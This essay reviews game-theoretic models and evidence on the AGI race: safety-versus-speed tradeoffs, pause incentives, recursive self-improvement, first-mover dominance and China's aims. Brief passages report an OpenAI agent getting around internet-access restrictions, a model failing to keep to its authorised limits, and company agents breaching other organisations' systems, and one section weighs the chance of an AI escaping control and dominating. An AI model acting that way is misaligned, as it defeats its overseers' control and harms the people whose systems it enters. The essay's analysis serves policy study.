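In the next case, each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. If two teams each set their safety at the same fraction *k* of their capability, the more capable team wins, so a team's chance of winning is *x*/µ. A team that lowers its safety by *ε* can overtake rivals up to *ε*/(1 − *k*) more capable than itself. Its expected gain is *kx* × *e* × *ε*/((1 − *k*)µ), and its expected loss is *ε* × *x*/µ. These are equal when *k* = 1/(1 + *e*), so bitter enemies set their safety at half their capability. With *n* teams, the fraction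 is 1/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)). Weak teams take the fewest precautions because they seldom win and so have little to lose by being reckless.

Finally, suppose that everyone's capability is public. The leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and chooses a safety of *s*. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would then be its chance of success. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team, so overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety as high as Δ/*e*, up to complete safety, without being overtaken. For example, a team that leads a bitter enemy (*e* = 1) by 0.3 can choose a safety of only 0.3.

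Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives the chance of disaster:

| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | µ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The percentages aren't forecasts, and they are high partly because the model assumes that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Comparing the rows is more useful. Danger falls when ability matters more or when there is less enmity between teams, and in these cases it rises with the number of teams.

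### Why knowing more can add danger

In every row, the teams are safest when they know nothing. In the third row, for example, two enemies who know nothing about their capabilities each have an even chance of winning without cutting corners. They take complete precautions because recklessness would endanger all of those victories. Once they learn both teams' capabilities, there is a 75% chance that the leader is less than 1 ahead and has to give up some precautions to stay in front. A bigger lead can't make the leader safer than before, because it was already taking complete precautions.

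Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everybody's depends on the case. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only if all the teams are weak. As µ rises, the chance of this falls faster than the chance of a close race, so public information is more dangerous in the third row. In the fourth row, lower enmity makes it more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability. Halving enmity doubles the safety a leader can maintain with a given lead, but it raises the safety of a team that knows only its own capability by just a third.

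AI developers know a good deal about each other because they release models every few weeks and publish their test scores. Governments shouldn't necessarily restrict this information. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. The teams in their model can't make agreements, so the model leaves out the main benefit of letting inspectors into a rival's laboratory.

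The model also leaves out time. The teams choose their level of safety once, and can't pause when a test goes wrong or learn from a small accident. The model also assumes that every team knows exactly how safe it is. A real developer might wrongly believe it was taking nearly complete precautions, which would add danger even without a rival.

### How many competitors are too many?

When teams know only their own capability, adding teams can make the race safer. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 6, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 2.1% to 0.5%, because it is unlikely that all five are weak. With a µ of 1, the same change raises the chance from 56% to 72%.

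*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gets a more consistent result by modelling how firms divide limited money and staff between speed and safety. In the model, if more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger part of its share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

In the same model, limits on computing power could make AGI less safe. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are only a few firms, it also makes AGI safer, because they can do more safety work, but if there are many, it makes AGI more dangerous. A government might therefore do better to reduce the number of developers than to ration each one's resources.

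In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), by contrast, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and each additional one makes them less reckless. The models therefore differ on whether a fifth AI company adds danger, but in each of them a second company does. They give more support to merging two leading projects into one than to reducing five companies to four.

### A catastrophe that nobody escapes by waiting

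In Armstrong and colleagues' model, fear of disaster makes developers more careful. Two enemies with a µ of 1 who know each other's capability have a 67% chance of disaster if they consider losing as bad as disaster, but only about 10% if they fear disaster ten times as much as losing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) finds instead that when two sides are both close to deploying AGI, the risk of catastrophe gives neither a reason to wait, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

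In Tan's model, whoever deploys AGI first pays a cost *I*. The AGI is aligned with probability π, and then brings its owner a value *V*. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each side *D*. If the winner takes everything, then:

- deploying first is worth π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- coming second is worth −(1 − π)*D*

The expected harm from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both cases, so it cancels out of the comparison. Deploying first is better for a side whenever π*V* is greater than *I*.

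Suppose two sides are racing to deploy an AGI that has an 80% chance of being aligned. The side that deploys first loses 10 by deploying and gains 100 if the AGI is aligned. If it is misaligned, it causes a catastrophe and each side loses 500. On average, deploying first is worth 80 − 100 − 10 = −30, and coming second is worth −100. If each side would lose 5,000 in a catastrophe, deploying first is worth −930 and coming second −1,000. Deploying first is better by 70 in both cases, even though each side would get 0 if nobody deployed.

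Tan calls the range of values of AGI for which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from 12.5 to 137.5 if a catastrophe causes a loss of 500, and extends to about 1,260 if the loss is 5,000. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which both sides rush towards an outcome they expect to regret.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that, above a certain number of competitors, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why the heads of AI companies warn about extinction while building AGI. It also gives them a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since rules that bind everyone would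 relieve each company of the pressure to cut corners.

Fear of a catastrophe can even make a developer move faster if it thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it expects its own AGI to be aligned with 80% probability and its rival's with 70%, and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 5,000. Deploying first is then worth an extra 500, because it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic reasoned similarly. By the same reasoning, a developer that trusted its rival's methods more than its own would have a reason to let the rival go first, but developers rarely have that much trust in a rival.

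Tan suggests two ways to make the sides wait. One is to require whoever deploys first to put up a large deposit, which they lose if they deploy without independent safety certification. Only the first side would bear this loss, so it wouldn't cancel out. To delay deployment for as long as is best for both sides together, the deposit would have to be twice the loss each side would suffer in a catastrophe. Tan accepts that nobody could put up that much for a global catastrophe, but smaller deposits would still help. The other way is to guarantee the loser a share of AGI's value. In the example where a catastrophe causes a loss of 500, a share of about 48% would have the same effect as the full deposit.

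In Tan's account, monitoring can either reduce or increase risk-taking. A leader that can confirm its rival is years from AGI can take its time over safety. But if monitoring shows that the leader is about to finish, the rival may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything.

### When holding back pays

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that a large enough catastrophe can make restraint stable. In their model, two countries each choose between cautious and accelerated development, and one of them is certain to build AGI. The first to build it gets a payoff of *A*, and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the cautious one finishes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the extra danger.

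Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2. A country then expects the following:

| Cost of the extra danger | Both are cautious | Only it accelerates | Only its rival accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 74 | 26 | 50 |
| 40 | 60 | 44 | −4 | 20 |

When the harm from the danger is 10, the country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. When the harm is 40, the country should be cautious if its rival is. The best response to a cautious rival changes when the harm reaches 24, which is the advantage a country gains by accelerating alone, (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

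But if the rival accelerates, the country should accelerate too, however great the danger. It gets 50 instead of 26, or 20 instead of −4, a gain of 24 in both cases. This is the same cancellation that Tan found. Even a very dangerous race can therefore continue indefinitely once both sides are in it, so Abraham and colleagues want each country to have ways of verifying that the other is holding back. They assume that both countries agree on how large the danger is, but a president who isn't worried about extinction would expect the payoffs in the first row of the table while his rival expects those in the second.

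Restraint is easier to sustain while AGI still seems distant. In a longer version of the game, the countries earn money from weaker AI each year until AGI arrives. Suppose the extra danger lowers a country's payoff by 10 units, and each country must commit to one policy. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, mutual caution is stable as long as a cautious country earns at least 1.6 units a year more than it would by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it must earn at least 14 more. But faster developers seem likely to earn more in the meantime, which would make mutual caution unstable. If countries can instead change policy and punish each other's acceleration by accelerating permanently, the threat of a race can deter cheating, provided that both would earn less in the race than under mutual caution and that AGI is far enough away.

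*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that cumulative dangers such as misuse and proliferation could create the conditions for cooperation.

Roussel and colleagues' formulas show that a country can gain by pausing even if its rival doesn't. Suppose two equally capable countries are in a winner-takes-all race, with moderate uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If one pauses, its chance of winning falls from 50% to about 32%, but if it wins, it wins safely, so the overall chance of catastrophe falls to about 10%.

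Pausing lowers the country's chance of a safe victory by about 10 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by about 5. This is worthwhile if the gap in value between losing and catastrophe is at least 2.2 times the gap between winning and losing. With less uncertainty, shortcuts decide the race more reliably, so the pausing country's chance of winning falls to 18%, and the first gap has to be almost nine times the second for pausing to be worthwhile.

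In this model, a country that has "paused" can still win, and whatever it builds is perfectly safe. In reality, a country that stopped work would have no chance of winning. Its rival would win, with the same 15% chance of catastrophe as before, so the pause would achieve nothing. For a country acting alone, the model is therefore a better argument for slow and careful development than for a moratorium.

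These models differ mainly in how much danger a country removes by holding back. In Tan's model it removes none, because the rival deploys anyway. In Abraham and colleagues' model it removes the extra danger if the rival holds back too. Roussel and colleagues think a careful country can remove some of the danger by itself, because it might finish first.

If restraint has even a moderate effect on the rival, Tan's result changes and the size of the catastrophe matters again. Suppose that when one side in his example holds back, the other deploys with a probability of 60% instead of certainty. If a catastrophe is worth −500, holding back is worth −60 and deploying first is still better at −30. If a catastrophe is worth −5,000, holding back is better, at −600 compared with −930 for deploying first.

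Tan accepts that his model describes a different moment from that of Abraham and colleagues. They study the choice before a race begins, whereas his players take the rival's acceleration as given. His model fits a situation in which two governments each have an AGI ready to deploy and neither expects the other to wait. No government is known to be in that position yet, so models in which each side can still influence the other seem more relevant for now. That could change quickly if both sides came close to AGI without an agreement.

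### People in a simulated race

All of these models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people actually behave. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

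In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more in that round, 2.4 units instead of 1 if the opponent chose safe development and 2 instead of 0.6 if the opponent chose unsafe. The game lasted nine rounds on average, and nobody knew in advance when it would end. The player who had gone further then won 100 units, or half that in a tie.

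Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback, which would wipe out her earnings from the game if she won or tied. A player who made the unsafe choice every time faced the maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on her group, and one who made it half the time faced half that risk.

These differences should have mattered a lot. In a nine-round game against an opponent who always played safe, a player who was always unsafe could expect to earn about 109 units if the maximum risk was 10%, 49 if it was 60% and 12 if it was 90%. Two players who always played safe would earn 59 each.

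The researchers preregistered their main predictions that players would be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's choices in a separate gambling task would predict how often they chose unsafe development. The results supported neither prediction. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, also didn't behave significantly differently from the others after the first round, once the analysis accounted for other influences.

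The more interesting findings are more tentative because they came from a search for other patterns in the data. Players tended to copy risky opponents. When two players were level and one had just played safe, her odds of choosing unsafe next were almost twice as high if her opponent had just chosen unsafe, which would raise an even chance to about 65%. Players who chose unsafe in the first round were also more likely to do so later.

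The paper's title refers to falling behind, and players did tend to take more risks when they were behind, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for copying. The effect of race position was barely statistically significant in one full analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another that left out players' first choices (*p* = 0.113). It also depended on what the player had done in the previous round.

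Every player had an opponent, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without one. Each player also risked only her own earnings, whereas a misaligned AGI would endanger everyone. Because each choice depended on everything that had happened earlier in the game, we can't be sure that one player's risky move caused the other's. Still, if developers behave like these players, showing them that their rivals are being careful may do more to make them careful than warning them about the danger.

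Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. In their model, if a company convincingly commits to going slower, its rivals slow down too.

### What the companies did

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

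The new condition is explicitly about competitors, which makes it the clearest sign of competitive pressure in either company's conduct. It resembles the public-information race, in which how careful the leader is depends on how far ahead it is. The change is easy to defend, because if Anthropic really is more careful than its competitors, stopping alone could let a less careful company get ahead. But the promise now matters least in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

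A weaker promise doesn't necessarily lead to riskier conduct. In the summer, after its models breached other organisations, Anthropic halted outside tests of their hacking abilities. It also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it disclosed on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI stopped more of its work. After the attack on Hugging Face, it began a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026).

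On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The company then said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Later that month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

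These decisions show that a company in a close race can stop some of its work, and even give up a release, without waiting for a law or a treaty. This counts against the strongest claim about competition, that a developer with rivals can never risk a pause. It is also some evidence against Tan's prediction that "warning shots" (disasters too small to be catastrophic) will fail to slow the race. But Tan was writing about the final decision to deploy AGI, when a developer that paused could lose everything, while these pauses set OpenAI and Anthropic back by weeks.

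The pauses were also too short to show what either company would do if safety required a year-long pause. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest training run. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, about two months after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after it disclosed its own pauses. A few weeks may have been enough to fix the faults the companies had found, so these dates don't prove that they resumed too early.

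We also don't know why the companies paused. A company whose agents have just attacked someone else's computers has good reason to stop even if it cares only about its reputation, its customers and the risk of lawsuits. It also gives up less by pausing while a competitor is dealing with similar problems. Both companies acted only after their agents had got into other people's systems, so the pauses don't show that either would stop in response to a warning the public never heard about.

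Companies may copy each other's caution as well as their risk-taking. After Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Evaluators inside both companies could record how long each model spent in safety testing and how many known faults it had at release. If testing regularly got shorter when a competitor was about to release a model, that would be much better evidence that competition makes developers take risks than anything the companies have published so far.

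## Would the first to reach AGI gain lasting dominance?

OpenAI and Anthropic could afford to pause for a few weeks in 2026. A pause like that would be much riskier if a few weeks could decide who dominates the world. For the country that builds AGI first to dominate the others, five things have to happen in turn:

1. Its AI becomes far more capable than its rivals' AI.
2. The better AI speeds up its science and engineering.
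3. This research produces much better weapons or great economic power.
4. The country produces the weapons or goods in large enough numbers to matter.
5. It uses them before its rivals catch up or find an answer.

If each of the five steps had a 90% chance of following from the one before, the chance of dominance would be about 59%. At 70% per step, it would be about 17%. A government could therefore think that a rival probably wouldn't gain dominance and still be frightened of that rival reaching AGI first. But even a winner that completes all five steps has to keep its rivals from catching up if its dominance is to last.

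### How six months could become twelve years

The value of a lead depends on how much the leader can do in that time. In this constructed example, a follower reaches every level of capability exactly six months after the leader. The table gives the gap in their capabilities as the number of months of research it would take to close at today's speed.

In the first case, progress is steady and the gap stays at six months. In the second, the leader's progress doubles in speed every three months, and the follower's does the same starting six months later. In the third, the doubling stops after a year and each side returns to today's speed.

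| Months from the start | Steady progress | Speed keeps doubling | Doubling stops after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 12 | 6 | 36 | 36 |
| 18 | 6 | 144 | 6 |
| 24 | 6 | 576 | 6 |

If the speed keeps doubling, the follower is behind by 12 years of ordinary research after 18 months and by 48 years after two years. If the doubling stops, the gap grows to three years and then shrinks back to six months as the follower goes through the same acceleration. In that case, the leader would have a large advantage for less than a year.

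A six-month lead could matter very little or a great deal, depending mostly on whether AI can keep speeding up AI research.

### Is AI research accelerating itself?

More capable AI does more research, but further discoveries get harder to make. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models both effects and finds that AI progress amplifies itself only if the extra research outpaces the growing difficulty.

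Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, made a rough estimate of this balance. They wanted to know whether AI progress could keep getting faster without any more researchers or chips, which they call "self-sustaining acceleration". They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. Their feedback loop has three parts:

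- Research effort makes training more efficient, so a model of a given ability needs less computing power. Efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so they assume that 1% more effort eventually brings 1% more efficiency.
- Efficient training makes models more capable. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.
- Capable models add to research effort. Suppose each extra point on the index adds *g*% to it.

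A 1% gain in efficiency then leads to a further gain of 0.065 × *g*%. The acceleration sustains itself if this is more than 1%, so *g* has to be above about 15.

To estimate *g*, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when the productivity benefit was close to zero, so *g* is about 9. At that value, a 10% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 6%, then about 3%, and the gains keep shrinking. If *g* were 20, the same 10% gain would lead to a further gain of 13%, then 17%, and the gains would keep growing.

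The true figure could be lower than 9. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, and faster engineers don't speed up the parts of research that depend on computing power. But the current figure could be higher, because 9 is an average over more than a year and Cunningham and colleagues expect *g* to be rising. Anthropic staff have since estimated the gain from the company's best internal model at about 12 times. If the gain did rise from 4 to 12 while the models improved by fewer than about seven points, *g* would be above 15. The two surveys may not be comparable, so this is only a reason not to rely on the lower estimate for long.

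Developers have published other signs of acceleration. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers and found that Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. These are the companies' own figures, and OpenAI's figure shows how much it uses AI, not how much it gains from it.

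METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is stronger evidence, but it doesn't prove that more doublings will follow, because better tools could speed up research once and then have no further effect. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* adds that a system can begin to amplify itself before anyone sees progress speed up, so the lack of a visible speedup doesn't rule out self-amplification.

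Forecasters surveyed by METR in August 2025 thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely. The median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines better methods with more chips, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, gave 8%. They answered before the evidence from 2026 was available.

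### What could end an acceleration

Even if AI research begins to accelerate itself, the acceleration may not last long. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. A company that suddenly gained a million AI researchers would still have the same number of chips for them to share. Some better methods also work well only in very large training runs, so a developer might discover them long before it could use them.

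Progress could also come in what Cunningham and colleagues call "growth spurts". Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost £50 million each, and AI learns to make one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total falls from £100 million to £50.5 million. After that, even making the first process free would save only another £0.5 million, and progress would slow until AI could improve the second. The last column of the table shows how such a spurt could affect a lead.

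AI might also improve much faster at work that is easy to check, such as making a program run faster, than at work that is hard to check, such as planning how to defeat a navy. An AI that was superb at improving AI could therefore be only slightly better than a rival's AI at military strategy.

Acceleration wouldn't necessarily widen the gap between developers either. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, when improvements spread between organisations, the whole field's progress can amplify itself even if no single organisation's would. If every developer learned of each discovery within weeks, they could all speed up together. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that even small differences in skill could create large gaps. In their model, a company with a *g* of 16 would keep accelerating with no extra staff or chips, while a competitor with a *g* of 14 would not.

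A country would need a large lead in AI capability to dominate its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare a country whose AI has reached level 30 with rivals at level 15 or level 29. The leading country might easily defeat the rival at level 15 but have little advantage over the one at level 29. They see no reason to assume there is a single level at which a country suddenly becomes able to dominate everyone below it.

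### From inventions to armies

A country that uses AGI to design a weapon still has to build it. Suppose a new kind of drone takes five years to invent and eighteen months to manufacture and introduce. If AGI cuts the five years to one month, the drones would still take nineteen months to arrive. Rivals could see the factories going up and use the time to prepare. AGI might speed up construction too, but it would need capable robots or many workers.

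*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which have many uses, rather than to a particular weapon such as a missile. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) studies how armed forces adopted electricity. Inventors produced the electric dynamo in 1866 and the transformer in 1886, but electrical equipment took decades to spread through armies and navies. The paper suggests that if AI follows the same timetable, its full military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s.

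The same history is less reassuring for countries that fall behind. Some scholars, including Horowitz, expect military AI to spread quickly because private companies develop most of it. Ding and Dafoe reply that armed forces need engineers, factories and suppliers to use such a broad technology, and that these take a long time to build. Before the First World War, Russia had good submarines and had pioneered electronic countermeasures, but it had no leading electrical companies. In 1914 the Russian army at Tannenberg had few telephones and little ability to encrypt its messages, so the Germans learned its marching orders and captured 100,000 men. A lead in AI could therefore take decades to matter militarily and then be hard to overcome.

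Electricity is only one case, though, and it couldn't speed up its own adoption. An AGI might shorten the delays that Ding and Dafoe describe, because it could redesign an army's equipment, write its manuals and train its technicians. Their timetable seems more convincing for AI that falls short of AGI. Even for AGI, it is a reason to expect physical weapons to take longer than software.

Cyberweapons are the main exception. A country could copy a program a million times in an afternoon and use it against a rival's power stations or banks the same day. Cyberattacks are probably the fastest way to turn a short lead in AI into power over other countries, but they would leave intact any weapons that don't depend on a network.

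### Could AGI defeat nuclear deterrence?

A country that can still destroy a few of an attacker's cities is very dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones are. James Fearon makes this argument in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He thinks that even a country without AGI would have many ways to preserve its deterrent:

- If AGI could break into the computers that control nuclear weapons, the country could disconnect them from every outside network.
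- If AGI could build a nearly perfect missile defence, the country could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities in advance, much as criminals smuggle drugs.
- If AGI could predict its generals' decisions, they could choose between plans by tossing a coin in private.

A surprise attack on nuclear forces would also have to work the first time. Suppose a country has 200 hidden weapons, and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is only about 13%, and on average two would survive. If the chance for each weapon were 99.9%, the chance of destroying them all would be 82%, but the attacker could never test the whole plan beforehand. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could know whether its forecast of such an attack was reliable.

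He admits he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash a country's leaders. He thinks discussing policy becomes pointless if we assume AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow. Even racing for such power would not make sense, because nobody could trust their own government with it.

Fearon's countermeasures need to be in place before the attack, and a government that thought superintelligence was science fiction might not have disconnected its computers or moved its weapons in time. Smuggling bombs into foreign cities would also be extremely dangerous in peacetime, since a discovery or an accident could start the war the bombs were meant to deter.

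Nuclear deterrence seems likely to protect a nuclear power from conquest unless the gap in capability is enormous. It does much less for most countries, which have no nuclear weapons and may have no ally willing to use them in their defense. It also doesn't stop a country with AGI from winning most of the world's trade. The first to reach AGI could therefore become much more powerful without being able to dominate every rival.

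### Theft and imitation

A follower can also catch up faster by training its own model on the leader's answers or by stealing the leader's model. In the same RAND collection, Miles Brundage cites reports that a hacker broke into OpenAI in 2023 and that a Chinese national stole trade secrets from Google in 2024. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level would keep out a powerful state's most determined efforts. People generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3, and reaching level 4 or 5 would take much longer than a few months.

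If progress is steady, theft could almost eliminate a lead. Theft helps the follower less if progress keeps doubling in speed. Suppose that after eighteen months, the follower in the earlier example is using models it stole one month after the leader finished them. The leader makes 32 months' worth of ordinary progress in that last month, so the follower is still 32 months behind. Without theft it would be 144 months behind, but a 32-month gap could still be dangerous.

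A stolen model is also useful only to a country with enough chips to run it and engineers who can improve it. AI might help its developer prevent theft by finding and repairing security weaknesses faster than spies can exploit them. Nobody yet knows whether advanced AI will help attackers or defenders more.

### What would the winner do next?

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asks supporters of racing what the United States would do if it built AGI a year or two before China. China would then know that AGI was possible, learn a good deal about how to build it, and hurry to catch up. Gwern considers four things the United States might do with its year:

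- sabotage Chinese AI projects with massive cyberattacks
- seek international approval to ban rival AGIs, and bomb China to enforce the ban
- share or license the technology to China
- enjoy very fast economic growth until Chinese AGIs arrive

The cyberattacks and the bombing risk war. Sharing gives up the advantage, and growing rich lets it run out. Gwern also rejects simply asking the AGI for a plan, because it might recommend one the government was already unwilling to carry out. Aschenbrenner's answer is to offer China a deal from a position of overwhelming strength. This requires a lead large enough for China to prefer the deal to catching up, so it depends on the kind of acceleration in the second column of the table.

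The first atomic bombs are a discouraging precedent for whoever builds AGI first. Gwern argues that once leaders of the Manhattan Project knew that Germany and Japan had no serious bomb projects, they should have asked what would come next. The United States was then the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, but it neither gained control over the Soviet Union nor prevented it from building its own.

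In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares AI with electricity, cars and computers. Thomas Edison and Henry Ford got rich, but their country didn't come to rule the others, and every developed country now has all three technologies. He accepts that nuclear weapons were different, because a country either had them or didn't. He expects AI to be more like the stealth bomber, where a country that falls behind has slightly worse aircraft instead of none.

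Ding and Dafoe's account of Tannenberg suggests that Alexander is too relaxed about ordinary technologies, since Russia lost an army because it was slow to adopt electricity. But Germany, which won the battle, was one of several countries with modern electrical industries, and none of them dominated the others. Alexander himself makes an exception for an AI that improves itself so quickly that a country six months behind finds its rival has fusion power and starships. He doubted this would happen, but he wrote before GPT-5 came out, and AI now does far more AI research than it did then.

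### A country's dominance or an AI's

An AI system's decisive advantage would give its country dominance only if the system did what the government wanted. Rendall and colleagues point out that a system that escapes control might itself end up at the top of the international order.

Katzke and Futerman warn that the speed needed for dominance leaves safety methods little time to catch up, and Alexander makes the same point about an explosion that happens overnight. A slower acceleration would leave more time for testing. But even in the constructed example, a developer that spent one month of the second year testing a model would be testing one already years out of date by ordinary standards, unless it paused development.

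Some invented numbers show how this affects the value of racing. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an explosion that produces a system able to overpower every rival, and a 50% chance that its developers control it. The country and its AI then each have a 15% chance of dominance. If racing raises the chance of an explosion to 40% but lowers the chance of control to 40%, the country's chance of dominance rises only to 16%, while the AI's rises to 24%.

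Unless alignment research keeps pace, a government is most likely to lose control of its AI during an intelligence explosion, even though it may hope that the explosion will secure its victory.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance, so they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. With that change, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back.

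## Is China racing, and would American restraint cost the lead?

Americans who support a race to AGI nearly always have China in mind as the rival. Slowing down is risky for the United States if China is trying to reach AGI first. But if China mainly wants its factories, hospitals and ministries to use AI, the United States may have nobody to race against yet. Either aim could produce a large and successful AI industry, so having one doesn't show which aim China has.

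### What the Chinese government wants

The Chinese government's clearest targets are for using AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan called "AI Plus", which aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to *Коммунисты и ИИ* ("Communists and AI", 2026), a column in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. China could reach these targets without building AGI, since uses such as reading hospital scans count toward them.

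Xi Jinping's timetable is also long. In July 2026 he called the years to 2030 a critical phase in making China a leading country in science and technology by 2035, according to Global Times' *Decoding the Book of Xi Jinping*.

His government has put up with a shortage of chips for the sake of self-reliance. 80,000 Hours reports that in January the United States approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off to protect Chinese chipmakers. If Beijing expected the next two years to decide who rules the world, it would probably have bought every chip it could get. Holding off seems more consistent with preparing for decades of rivalry.

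China is also unusually open for a country in an arms race. Most of its leading companies let anyone download their best models, and Xi backed open source in a speech in Shanghai in July (discussed in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*). Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. But a country that is behind gives up less by being open, because it has fewer secrets to lose and needs customers. It would be stronger evidence that China isn't racing if Beijing still allowed this openness once Chinese models were the best in the world.

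### What Chinese laboratories are trying to build

Chinese AI companies sound more intent on racing than their government does. In September, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere published a five-stage road map to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In the first stage, a system carries out improvements that engineers have designed. Later it chooses its own upgrades and decides what new information it needs, and in the last stage it keeps refining the methods for improving AI. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* says the researchers expect automated research to give developers a competitive advantage, but they offer no timetable.

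The same month, Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, said it would put about 60% of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising into its next models and a "fully self-training system". Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese developers as trying to close the gap with Anthropic in this field.

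People who think China is racing can fairly cite all this, since an intelligence explosion would begin with this kind of research. If a Chinese company succeeded, the state could take over its work within days. Beijing could also be running a secret programme, as Washington did in 1942. A policy of using AI everywhere also pays for engineers and data centres that a race would later need, so China could change its aims before outsiders noticed.

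But companies have their own reasons to pursue self-improving AI. It would cut their costs, and promising it helps them raise money. The blogger jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have begun to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, they expect the technology to be very profitable, but not to let whoever builds it first dominate everyone else.

Several Chinese companies are evidently trying to build AGI, and their government wants them to do well. There is much less evidence that the government is organising them to build AGI before the United States does.

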